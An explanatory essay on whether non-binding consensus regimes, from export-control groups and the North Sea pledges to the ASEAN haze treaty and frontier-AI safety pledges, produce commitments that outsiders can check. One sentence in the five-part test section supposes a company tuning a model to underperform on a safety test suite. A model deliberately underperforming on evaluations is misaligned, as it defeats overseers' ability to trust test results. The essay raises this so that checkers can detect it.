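# Can non-binding consensus regimes produce checkable commitments on dangerous technology?

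## What makes a commitment non-binding, and what makes it checkable?

Non-binding consensus regimes are standing arrangements in which states or companies make public promises about a shared problem that no court could enforce. Governments use them to restrict exports of missile parts and of chemicals that could go into weapons, and to give one another notice of large military exercises. Since 2023, governments and companies have made similar promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These regimes usually decide by consensus, which means any member can block a decision by objecting.

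A commitment is checkable if someone other than the promiser can establish from evidence whether it has been fulfilled. This is separate from whether the commitment is binding. Some non-binding regimes have produced numerical limits and let outsiders check compliance by counting, while some legally binding treaties contain hardly anything an outsider could test. Still, a group that needs every member's assent and threatens no penalties can easily end up with promises too vague to test.

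### Treaties, political commitments and voluntary codes

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A state that breaks one owes reparation, and the injured states may take proportionate countermeasures. A politically binding document can look much like a treaty, but its participants intend no legal obligation. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) give the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as the best-known example. In it, the states of the two Cold War blocs made commitments on security and human rights, and specified that the text could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. If one state broke its commitments, the others could protest and apply political pressure, but they had no legal claim. A voluntary code is a set of standards that companies or public bodies choose to follow, such as the guidelines for multinational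 companies published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

Political documents and voluntary codes consist of non-binding commitments, which are public promises by states or companies that create no legally enforceable obligation. Such documents can be hard to tell from treaties, and the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to distinguish them. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the drafting committee's first five conclusions. The participants' common intention determines whether a text is binding. An express clause that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though other provisions, such as a clause on settling disputes, may point the other way. The title counts for little. For example, the International Court of Justice has treated a "memorandum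 of understanding" between Kenya and Somalia as a binding treaty.

An agreement can be binding even if neither side can take the other to court, as is the case with many treaties. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, insisted that the difference between binding and non-binding agreements is whether international law governs them.

Soft law is a looser term that covers non-binding documents and also treaties too vaguely worded or too weakly supervised to enforce. Hardening is the conversion of a non-binding promise into a treaty, a law or a licence condition. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was explicitly aspirational, hardened when states wrote many of its rights into a binding covenant.

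### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and international lawyers, describe the legal character of an arrangement along three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to third parties to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes or to make further rules.

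One scale for precision runs from determinate rules, which leave only narrow questions of interpretation, to wording that makes it "impossible to determine whether conduct complies". A treaty can be almost that imprecise. For example, the labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement required its parties to "provide for high labor standards", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires "negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament.

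Whether a commitment is binding, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives an outside body can vary independently. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but it mostly encouraged action in general terms. The 1987 Montreal Protocol added precise binding rules but gave no outside body much authority over them. The Helsinki Final Act was non-binding but moderately precise.

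Strong delegation, such as to a court, almost never goes with low legal obligation, so members of a non-binding regime who want someone to check compliance will usually have to rely on observers, inspectors or a secretariat. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision can also limit delegation, since an exact rule leaves a third party less to decide. In 1998, for example, the United States pressed for tightly worded definitions of each crime in the charter of the International Criminal Court because it wanted to limit the court's authority.

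Vague wording does more damage in agreements between states than in domestic law. A domestic court can define a phrase like "due care" case by case, but between states, the party whose conduct is in question usually interprets the wording.

None of the three dimensions measures access to evidence, which may matter most for checking whether a commitment is kept. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water delegated almost no authority, but its parties could still check much of each other's compliance because an explosion in the open air leaves traces that other countries' instruments can detect.

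### Binding texts with soft contents

The Southeast Asian agreement on smoke haze and the world's fisheries pacts are legally binding, unlike the export-control groups with which discussions of soft regimes often class them. The haze agreement is a treaty that the members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, signed in 2002. It defines a party as a member state that "has consented to be bound", and it needed six ratifications to enter into force. ASEAN records ratifications or approvals from all ten signatories.

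The treaty's softness lies in its terms. Each party must take "appropriate measures" to monitor fires, and its own national centre supplies the data. The treaty sets no limits on smoke, burned area or the number of fires. Other states may help fight a fire only with the consent of the state where it burns, contributions to the common fund are voluntary, and the parties settle disputes "amicably by consultation or negotiation". The firmest duty is to start "immediate action" when fires break out, but the treaty does not define how much action is enough. A later protocol could add exact standards, much as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone, but the parties can adopt one only by consensus, so a state with many fires could block it.

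Most fisheries conventions are also binding treaties. They oblige members to cooperate in conserving fish stocks, but the catch limits generally come from periodic decisions, and in many of these bodies a member can block those decisions or opt out of them.

The export-control groups are different because they impose no legal obligations at all. They are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological items), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses). GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes all four as "voluntary, nonbinding arrangements". A single member can block a decision, each government decides for itself how to interpret decisions, and the groups have no explicit way to make a member comply. Yet they maintain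 detailed lists of goods, which members write into national law, so exporters in those countries are legally bound by controls that their governments adopted voluntarily.

### What a kept promise proves

Monitoring is collecting information about what the parties do, and verification is using that information to judge whether a party kept a particular promise. A regime can have plenty of monitoring and very little verification. The whaling treaties set total quotas, governments reported their catches, and compliance looked almost perfect in those reports. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, notes that evidence then emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its figures and may have gone far over its quotas. Reports had come in for years, but the Soviet figures came from the government whose compliance was in question.

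Even accurate reports of compliance would not have shown that the whaling regime was effective. Compliance is behaviour that matches the promise, whatever caused it, while effectiveness is the change in behaviour or harm that the arrangement itself caused. For most of the regime's history, the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so meeting them was weak evidence that the regime had changed anything. Raustiala gives a starker example. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, and those states came into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without doing anything to carry them out.

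An agreement can also work when a state fails to comply with it. If a country promises to halve its emissions of a pollutant but cuts them by only 40 per cent, it has broken its promise. But if it would have cut nothing without the promise, the agreement has worked rather well. Compliance is also a threshold. Putnam observes in *Resurrecting Compliance* that a state that does more than a treaty requires can let its conduct get worse for some time before it breaches the treaty.

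The value of a compliance record depends on the treaty's depth. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper compares treaties to the pieces a school orchestra plays. Orchestras in a district that cuts rehearsals may play as few wrong notes as those in another district because they have chosen easier pieces, so a school board member who counts wrong notes can't conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

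Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using as a baseline either the situation when the agreement was signed or a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that both are crude.

### A five-part test

Whether outsiders can check a promise is easier to settle, since it depends mostly on the wording. A checkable promise has five parts: a named party, a defined act or limit, a date, specified evidence, and a checker with access to that evidence. A company promise such as "We will manage serious risks responsibly" has none of these parts, but each can be added separately.

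1. *Named party.* "We" could mean a parent company, one laboratory inside it or a whole industry. Put "Company A and its subsidiaries".
2. *Defined act or limit.* "Manage", "serious" and "responsibly" all leave the judgement to the company. Put a test and a score above which the company will not release a model.
3. *Date.* Without one, the company can always say that it is still working on the matter. Put a starting date, and a deadline before each release.
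4. *Specified evidence.* Put the complete test logs, and also the company's records of computing use. The logs show how the tested models scored. Only the computing records can show whether the company left a model out.
5. *Checker with access.* Put an outside institute that receives the evidence, can run the tests again and publishes what it finds.

The result might read:

> From 1 March 2027, Company A and its subsidiaries will run test suite T on every model they train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use it. They will not release a model that scores above 20 per cent. At the start of those 30 days, Company A will give Institute B the full test logs, its records of computing use and access to the model. Before release, Institute B will publish whether the company has met these terms.

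This promise is as non-binding as the first one. Company A can still abandon it, but Institute B could now notice. The promise may also be shallow. If no model the company plans to build would score above 5 per cent, a limit of 20 per cent changes nothing, just as a whaling quota set at the industry's own demand did not. Company A could also tune a model to do badly on test suite T, so the institute needs staff who know how to look for that.

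### Where the regimes stand

The table sorts the main regimes by legal force, precision and who checks compliance. Two of them are politically binding arrangements that gave outsiders unusually broad access. The La Jolla Agreement of 1992 limited the number of dolphins that tuna boats could kill in the eastern Pacific. The Vienna Document, which European and North American states first adopted in 1990, covers military forces and exercises.

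| Regime | Binding? | Precise? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN haze agreement | Yes, a treaty | Low | Members supply national data; a regional weather centre in Singapore monitors fires and smoke |
| Most fisheries conventions | Yes, treaties | Mixed: general duties, with numerical catch limits where members adopt them | Mostly members, through their own catch reports; observers on board in some fisheries |
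| La Jolla Agreement | No | High | Observers on board and an international review panel |
| Export-control groups | No | High on which goods to control, low on when to refuse a sale | Each government, with some sharing of licensing decisions |
| Vienna Document | No | High | Inspectors from other participating states |
| AI companies' safety pledges | No | Mixed, often low | Mostly the companies themselves |
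| Government declarations on AI | No | Low | Usually no designated checker |

AI has two rows because both companies and states make pledges, and the legal background differs. The International Law Commission's draft covers states, their public bodies and international organisations. It leaves out private entities, as Fife explains, so a company's safety pledge does not meet even the official definition of a non-binding international agreement. Domestic law may still apply, for instance if the pledge misleads customers or investors. Government declarations are hard to assess against the first part of the test, the named party, because the conduct that would have to change is often that of a company that did not sign.

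## Why would anyone keep a promise that no court enforces, and do binding promises do better?

A state that breaks a political pledge owes no reparation, but its partners may stop keeping their side, other governments may trust it less, and its own voters may object. Most treaties depend on the same pressures, because few treaty disputes reach a court. Scholars disagree about how much these pressures can achieve and how much legal force adds.

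### Reasons to keep a non-binding promise

The simplest reason is reciprocity: if two states each gain from the other's restraint, each has a reason to hold back for as long as the other does. This works poorly when only one side can harm the other. A country upstream can pollute a river, for example, without the country downstream being able to retaliate in kind. Reciprocity also works poorly in large groups, where a member that retaliates by polluting or overfishing also hurts the members that kept their word. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, whom Downs and colleagues quote, adds that a single violation often does too little harm to be worth retaliating against.

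States also want to protect their reputations, because a government with a record of keeping promises finds partners more easily. Downs and Jones call reputation the "linchpin" of the dominant theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. Reputation deters a breach only if other governments learn of the breach and hold it against the offender in a later deal. They may not do so, since a government that exaggerates its pollution cuts can still be trusted as a military ally.

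Pressure can come from inside the country too. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, argues that this pressure is strongest in rich democracies, where campaigners can organise, newspapers can report a broken promise and independent courts can hold ministers to the laws that implement it. These critics can measure their government against an international target. Marc Levy, who studied Europe's acid rain agreements, compared them to a "tote-board", the public display of odds and results at a racetrack, because countries post their intentions and suffer scorn when they fall short. For this to work, the target has to be public and fairly precise, but it doesn't have to be legally binding.

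Sometimes a party has no wish to break the promise. The United States led the negotiation of the 1972 London convention on dumping waste at sea after passing a national law against such dumping. Victor notes that scores of other countries had never intended to dump anything, so they could comply without changing what they did.

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly mean to comply. As Downs and colleagues summarise it, this "managerial" school attributes most breaches to vague texts, to governments without the money or staff to keep their promises, or to social and economic changes that nobody could control. The school therefore rejects punishment as the remedy and recommends that members talk through disputes, help one another with money and expertise, and make their conduct more visible. Chayes and Chayes thought visibility would also deter the occasional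 deliberate cheat, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating.

All of these reasons apply to political pledges, but several may be stronger for treaties. *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) collects the arguments. Charles Lipson wrote in 1991 that treaties "visibly stake the parties' reputations to their pledges". Lipson and the legal scholar Andrew Guzman both discuss the consequences a violator can then face, from losing its reputation as a reliable partner to specific and damaging retaliation. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that legal obligation makes it harder for a state to interpret its promise to suit itself. Many countries also need their legislature's approval to join a treaty, which makes it harder for a later government to back out. The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the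 Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* adds that states judge one another's breaches of law more harshly than breaches of political commitments, and that legal duties become part of ministries' routines.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Game theorists usually study unenforced promises with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both keep the agreement. Both cheat if they play only once, but when they play repeatedly, the prospect of losing future cooperation can persuade them to keep the agreement, provided that cheating is likely enough to be detected.

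The required likelihood depends on five quantities:

- T is the temptation, a player's payoff in a round when it cheats and the other complies.
- R is the reward, each player's payoff in a round when both comply.
- P is the penalty, each player's payoff in a round after cooperation has collapsed. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Impatient players have a low δ, and so do players who doubt that the relationship will last.
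- q is the probability that the other player detects cheating in the round when it happens. Detection ends cooperation for good.

A player that always complies receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player that cheats once gains T − R straight away. With probability q, it then loses R − P in every later round, and the present value of that loss is δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

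qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Rearranging gives the minimum probability of detection:

**q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))**

A player that plans to cheat in every round until someone notices faces exactly the same threshold.

Suppose R is 3, P is 1, T is 5 and δ is 0.9. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/0.1, or 30. Cheating once brings an extra 2 now. If the other player notices, the present value of future payoffs falls from 27 to 9, a loss of 18. Cheating therefore breaks even when the chance of detection is 2/18, or about 0.11. The table varies the temptation T and the discount factor δ, and holds R and P fixed.

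| Temptation (T) | Discount factor (δ) | Minimum chance of detection per round (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.6 | None is enough: the formula gives 2.33 |

When players are patient and the temptation to cheat is modest, promises can hold even with poor monitoring. At q = 0.11, a persistent cheat would go nine rounds on average before being caught, and cheating would still leave it worse off. If players are impatient and the temptation is large, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because one round of it gains more than the cheat could lose later.

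Legal status is not in the formula, so it matters only if it changes one of the quantities that are, for instance if a court can impose a fine that reduces T, or if a treaty brings inspectors who raise q. The managerial remedies, money and technical help, raise R by making compliance easier, which narrows the gap between T and R. Where the parties share an interest, T is no larger than R, so the threshold is zero or below and nobody needs to check compliance.

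The model makes strong assumptions: there are only two players, the payoffs never change, and there is no known last round. It also assumes that a victim learns of cheating only when monitoring detects it, not from its own losses, and that monitoring never accuses an honest player. If monitoring falsely accused an honest player in 5 per cent of rounds, the threshold in the table's top row would rise from 0.11 to 0.21, because even honest players would expect cooperation to collapse before long and so would have less to lose by cheating.

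The shakiest assumption may be that detection ends cooperation. If the other players keep cooperating after they detect a violation, no value of q is high enough. Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" addressed this problem. Downs and colleagues take an example from the Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s, which allowed the great powers to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga came out closer to 36,000 tons, and the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

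### When inspection gives away secrets

Inspections can raise q when it is too low, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this remedy often fails in military matters, because inspectors who can see whether a base holds forbidden weapons can also see how best to attack it. An arms control deal must be transparent enough for the other side to catch cheating, yet leave the inspected state secure. When the access needed to catch cheating also helps the other side plan an attack, there may be no level of inspection that is enough for one state and safe for the other.

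Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If the arming state admits no inspectors, a deal can still hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret investment produces new arms, and τ is the chance that spies or satellites catch an investment that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the two states save by having a deal. W is what a conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had its new arms, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of investing. The left side is the most the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain from arming. Inspectors help by raising τ, but they may also shift the balance of power so far that the watching state prefers to break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

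Coe and Vaynman test this on three rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had no forbidden weapons programme left to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it did allow never convinced other governments that the programmes had ended, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France refused broad limits on arms without inspections, while Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could count from outside the other's territory.

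Coe and Vaynman count the Washington naval limits as a relative success because states could check battleship construction by espionage. That seems at odds with the overweight ships that Downs and colleagues describe, but both accounts are probably right. A shipyard can't hide a battleship for long, but a few thousand extra tons inside a hull are much harder to see. Ordinary spying could be enough to check a limit on the number of ships, while checking a limit on tonnage required someone on board with a plan of the ship.

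Later work examines what eases or worsens the trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study technologies with both civilian and military uses, where states want to restrain the military use and keep the civilian one. Inspectors then have to establish both that a facility exists and what it is for, which usually takes more access. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that political upheaval inside a rival state, such as a change of leader, can allow agreements that were not possible before.

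The trade-off applies to rivals who might fight each other. Measuring phosphorus in a river reveals nothing that would help an invader, so secrecy explains little of the weak checking in environmental agreements. The usual problem with those agreements is that countries promised little.

### Easy promises and reluctant members

The managerial school's main evidence is that states mostly comply with their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violators. Downs and colleagues argue that states comply largely because their promises are easy to keep, and that more demanding promises would need stronger enforcement.

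They illustrate this with a tariff game in which two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement, and δ is 0.95. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A threat to suspend the treaty for two rounds can protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to suspend it for ever can't protect a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern requires little more than that the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty.

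Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in real agreements. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. Its successor required some cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The treaties at the end of the Cold War went much deeper, and one cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent. They hesitate to count these treaties as deep cooperation, because the Soviet system that would serve as the baseline was disappearing anyway. That is reasonable, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because they can set aside a deep agreement without enforcement by saying it was less deep than it looked.

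Environmental treaties fit the objection well. Victor describes the binding 1985 protocol on sulphur, which required European states to cut their emissions by 30 per cent from the 1980 level within eight years. Several had done so almost as soon as they signed, because they were already cleaning up urban air. Under the 1971 Ramsar Convention on wetlands, a country can comply by listing a single site and making a minimal effort to protect it. Governments are supposed to report on their own conduct under most environmental agreements, but hardly anyone checks the data closely or does much with them.

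These critics disagree about the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before it was ratified, and cite economists who thought it mainly recorded what polluters were already willing to do. Victor doubts that the industrial democracies would have banned nearly all the worst chemicals so quickly without it. The protocol became stricter as substitutes appeared, so it may have begun as a shallow agreement and turned into a deep one.

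Consensus makes shallow promises more likely. Suppose four states would accept pollution cuts of 50, 40, 30 and 10 per cent. If each holds a veto, the group will agree on 10. Arild Underdal, who studied fisheries agreements in the north-east Atlantic, called this the "law of the least ambitious program". The other three can secure a larger cut by paying the reluctant state, as the ozone regime did when it spent nearly a billion dollars helping developing countries give up ozone-depleting chemicals. They can also go ahead without that state if the problem can be solved without everyone.

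The veto also weakens checking. Victor reports that the ozone treaty's members put off designing a procedure for handling violations until they had settled most of the commitments. By then each country could guess whether it might be accused of a violation, and those that feared strong enforcement would accept only a mild procedure. When Russia later failed to comply, it changed course because of large payments and threats of trade sanctions, both of which came from outside that procedure. The members might have got stronger checks if they had agreed on them before the commitments.

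Members of the world trade system gave up a veto when they created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s. Under the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the panel's report and any retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. Now a report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. The same negotiations also brought much deeper cuts in trade barriers. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted these deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement, as their model predicts.

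### The North Sea pledges

Nervous governments can agree by consensus on more than a trivial promise if it carries no legal risk. A state that fears a lawsuit or a rigid obligation will sign only what it is sure it can do, but it may accept a higher target if it can miss it without breaking the law. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff took this side in a large 1998 study of environmental commitments, arguing, according to Köppel and Sprinz, that soft law had done more than binding treaties to change behaviour.

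The pollution pledges for the North Sea are the standard example. In London in November 1987, ministers from eight countries and the European Commission adopted a political document, the North Sea Conference's *Ministerial Declaration* (1987). They aimed for a cut "of the order of 50%" between 1985 and 1995 in the total amount of persistent toxic substances reaching the sea through rivers. They set the same target for phosphorus and nitrogen, which feed the algae that use up the water's oxygen. Two years earlier, most of Europe had needed a binding treaty to agree on a 30% cut in sulphur.

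The pledge did better than most on the five-part test but had gaps. It had a date and a rough number. The ministers promised to set up procedures for monitoring pollution and reporting the results, and to meet again in 1990 to review progress. But the target for toxic substances was for the total, with no figure for any one country or chemical. The target for phosphorus and nitrogen applied only to areas where they were likely to cause pollution, so a government could argue that it didn't apply to its coast.

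Other parts of the declaration were easier to check. The ministers agreed to stop the dumping of industrial waste in the North Sea by the end of 1989, except for harmless materials. They also agreed to cut the burning of waste at sea by at least 65 per cent by the start of 1991 and end it by the end of 1994. Dumping and burning at sea require ships and government permits, which are easier to count than chemicals washing out of thousands of fields and drains.

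The ministers tightened the pledge at their next meeting, within three years and with no new treaty to ratify. The North Sea Conference's *Hague Declaration* (1990) set a cut of 50 per cent or more for each substance on a list, so a large fall in one chemical could no longer make up for a rise in another. In Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the prime minister reported an agreement to cut the most dangerous substances, cadmium, mercury, dioxins and lead, by at least 70 per cent by 1995.

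Most of the countries had roughly halved their phosphorus by the deadline, since much of it came from sewage and detergents and treatment works could remove it. Nitrogen fell by much less because most of it came from farms, and governments had to change the habits of many farmers. The North Sea Conference's *Ministerial Declaration of the Fourth International Conference* (1995) records that agriculture ministers joined a special meeting in 1993 to discuss difficulties with the pledges on nutrients and pesticides. The North Sea Conference's *Progress Report* (2002) still reported reductions against the 50 and 70 per cent targets seven years after they fell due.

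The 50 per cent target, though missed, may still have done more than a sulphur target that several countries had already met at the start. But it is hard to say how much of the fall in pollution the pledges caused, because in 1991 the European Community passed binding laws on sewage treatment and on nitrates from farming that required many of the same changes. The pledges deserve some of the credit if they helped those laws to pass, but they may have added little if the laws would have come anyway.

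Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared North Sea cooperation with agreements on air pollution and fishing subsidies. They too found that governments agree on ambitious goals more easily in soft-law bodies. The main reason was that soft instruments are more flexible, rather than that such bodies avoid ratification by parliaments or that members worry less about the cost of complying. This finding concerns what governments are willing to promise, which in farming can be far from what they carry out. Köppel and Sprinz cite work by Skjærseth on Norway, where adding binding rules to the non-binding ones did not necessarily improve how farmers and officials put the nutrient commitments into practice.

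### What the comparative studies found

Köppel and Sprinz made one of the few direct statistical comparisons of binding and non-binding agreements. They studied fifteen binding and nine non-binding agreements on water quality in European rivers that cross or form borders. Their data come from measuring stations within five kilometres of a border and cover 39 rivers and 43 pairs of countries, with the main analysis running from 1990 to 2007. They measured pollution by biological oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes consume over five days as they break down sewage and other organic matter. Cleaner water has a lower biological oxygen demand.

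Köppel and Sprinz compared changes in rivers with an agreement against changes in rivers without one. Rivers were getting cleaner all over Europe, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of every agreement. They also controlled for population, income, trade, democracy, water flow and European Union membership. Binding agreements improved their index of water quality by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.09. The index is a logarithm, and if it is a natural one, this improvement means roughly a quarter less oxygen demand. The estimated effect of non-binding agreements was almost exactly zero.

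They then divided the agreements by precision and delegation. "Strong" in the table means high on both together, and "weak" means low.

| Type of agreement | Estimated improvement in the index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, strong | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Binding, weak | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Non-binding, strong | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Non-binding, weak | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Köppel and Sprinz conclude that binding agreements do better than non-binding ones and that strong binding agreements do best. The order of the estimates supports this, but the differences between them are less certain. The estimate for strong binding agreements is 0.22 higher than for strong non-binding ones, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance. The estimates for strong non-binding agreements and weak binding ones are about the same.

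The top row depends on one river system, because all the strong binding agreements were on the Danube. When Köppel and Sprinz left the Danube out, they had no strong binding agreements to test. When they compared only the Danube with unregulated rivers, the estimate for strong binding agreements was negative but too uncertain to interpret. In both cases, binding agreements as a group still did better. In another check, which controlled for the building of sewage works, strong binding agreements appeared to make the water worse. That check is weak evidence because it lost nearly half of the data and because sewage works are presumably how a good agreement cleans a river.

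Selection could also explain part of the main result. Countries that were ready to spend on clean water may have been more willing to sign a binding agreement, and would have cleaned up their rivers without one. Comparing each river with its own past controls for lasting differences between countries, but not for a change of attitude that led a country both to sign and to build sewage works.

Earlier studies disagree. Köppel and Sprinz cite 2011 work by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, who found that compliance was at best slightly higher with binding rules, and that non-binding agreements did better at solving the problem. The studies also measure different things. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff looked at behaviour, such as whether governments and firms changed their practices, while Köppel and Sprinz looked at water quality, which may not improve even when a pledge prompts a great deal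 of activity.

A much larger review suggests that being binding isn't enough. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the review, which they and colleagues published in 2022. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, put the results on a common scale and pooled the 82 better studies. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable intended effects. Among these less successful treaties, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

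The finding on transparency is weaker evidence against checkable promises than it looks, because the detection formula predicts the same result when detection has no consequences. The review also counts a treaty with a reporting duty as transparent even if governments write the reports themselves and nobody reads them, so it can't distinguish this kind of reporting from inspection by outsiders with good access.

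Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties from larger negotiating forums had weaker effects, and suggest that consensus among more countries weakens the text. The studies they reviewed found larger effects at signing than at ratification or when the treaty took legal force, which they take as a hint that negotiating and signing in public change behaviour more than the legal process does. If so, a non-binding pledge could have some of the same effect, since ministers negotiate and sign it in much the same way. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change. And because the review covered only treaties, it does not show whether non-binding pledges would have done better or worse than treaties.

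*The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares a European Union air pollution directive with the United Nations' Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides. The directive reduced emissions more, and the protocol's apparent effect came from countries that were also subject to EU law. The study calls the protocol "soft", although it is a binding treaty. Enforcement probably explains the difference here too, because the EU can enforce its directives.

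## What did satellite monitoring of the ASEAN haze agreement achieve?

Smoke from Indonesian forest and peat fires has drifted over Malaysia and Singapore in most very dry years since the 1990s. Outsiders can watch these fires more easily than most kinds of pollution, because satellites pass over Sumatra and Borneo several times a day and a regional centre in Singapore publishes what they detect. The fires have continued despite this monitoring, burning at least 2.88 million hectares of Indonesia between January and October 2026. Monitoring gave governments earlier warnings and the same information about where land was burning, but it seldom showed who was responsible, and the haze agreement sets no penalty for anyone who is identified.

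### From a task force to a haze-free 2030

The monitoring began before the treaty. ASEAN set up its Specialised Meteorological Centre in Singapore in 1993, and its 1995 Cooperation Plan on Transboundary Pollution created a haze task force of officials. After severe fires in 1997, environment ministers endorsed a Regional Haze Action Plan. *Reflecting on Southeast Asia’s transboundary haze response history* (Sok, Peteru and colleagues, 2024) reports that this plan made the Singapore centre the hub for tracking fires and issuing warnings, at first for the southern part of the region and by 2002 for all of it.

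ASEAN's members signed the haze agreement in June 2002, and it took effect in November 2003. Indonesia, where most of the fires burn, was not yet a party. According to ASEAN, Indonesia ratified the agreement on 14 October 2014 and completed the process by depositing the papers on 20 January 2015. By then the treaty had bound Indonesia's neighbours for more than eleven years.

One of the worst fire seasons on record came that year. The parties responded with a roadmap for 2016–2020, whose stated vision was a "Transboundary Haze-Free ASEAN by 2020". Large fires returned in 2019. In August 2023 the parties adopted a second roadmap, which kept the vision but moved the date to 2030.

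### What the agreement leaves out

Under the treaty, a state harmed by haze can do very little with good evidence. Even if Malaysia proved that smoke over Kuala Lumpur came from a particular Indonesian district, its remedy would still be to consult and negotiate. The agreement provides no court or arbitrator to settle disputes, and no fines, trade measures or suspension for a state that does too little.

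The members agreed to start the voluntary Haze Fund with seed money for emergencies and joint projects. In September 2026, when smoke had returned to the region, Malaysia was still proposing a long-term funding mechanism, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia calls for science‑based co-operation and long‑term ASEAN funding* (2026).

The agreement requires a country's consent to outside help, so Indonesia was entitled to refuse it during the 2026 fires. By mid-October Indonesia had sent more than 60,000 people and about 50 aircraft to fight the fires but had not accepted offers from Malaysia and Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Why is the haze so bad in Southeast Asia this year?* (2026). CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026) reports that Indonesia declined Singapore's offer that month.

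### From a hotspot to a defendant

Satellites detect fires by their heat. An infrared sensor divides the ground into squares between a few hundred metres and a kilometre across, and software flags any square much hotter than its surroundings as a hotspot. A hotspot may contain one fire or several, and some fires never produce a hotspot because they burn under cloud, go out between satellite passes or smoulder in peat. Peat, a soil made of partly decayed plants, is normally waterlogged, but once drained it can burn underground for weeks at fairly low temperatures.

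The Singapore centre combines hotspots with smoke and wind observations to set an alert level for the region. A high level means that fires are persisting and smoke is likely to cross a border. Health officials can use the alert, but it covers a whole region and does not identify who is responsible for the fires.

Someone has to visit the site to learn how a fire began and who was there. The country where the fire is must do this, because the agreement gives its neighbours no right to send inspectors. The best substitute for outsiders is a burn scar, the outline of blackened land that an analyst finds by comparing satellite images from before and after the fire.

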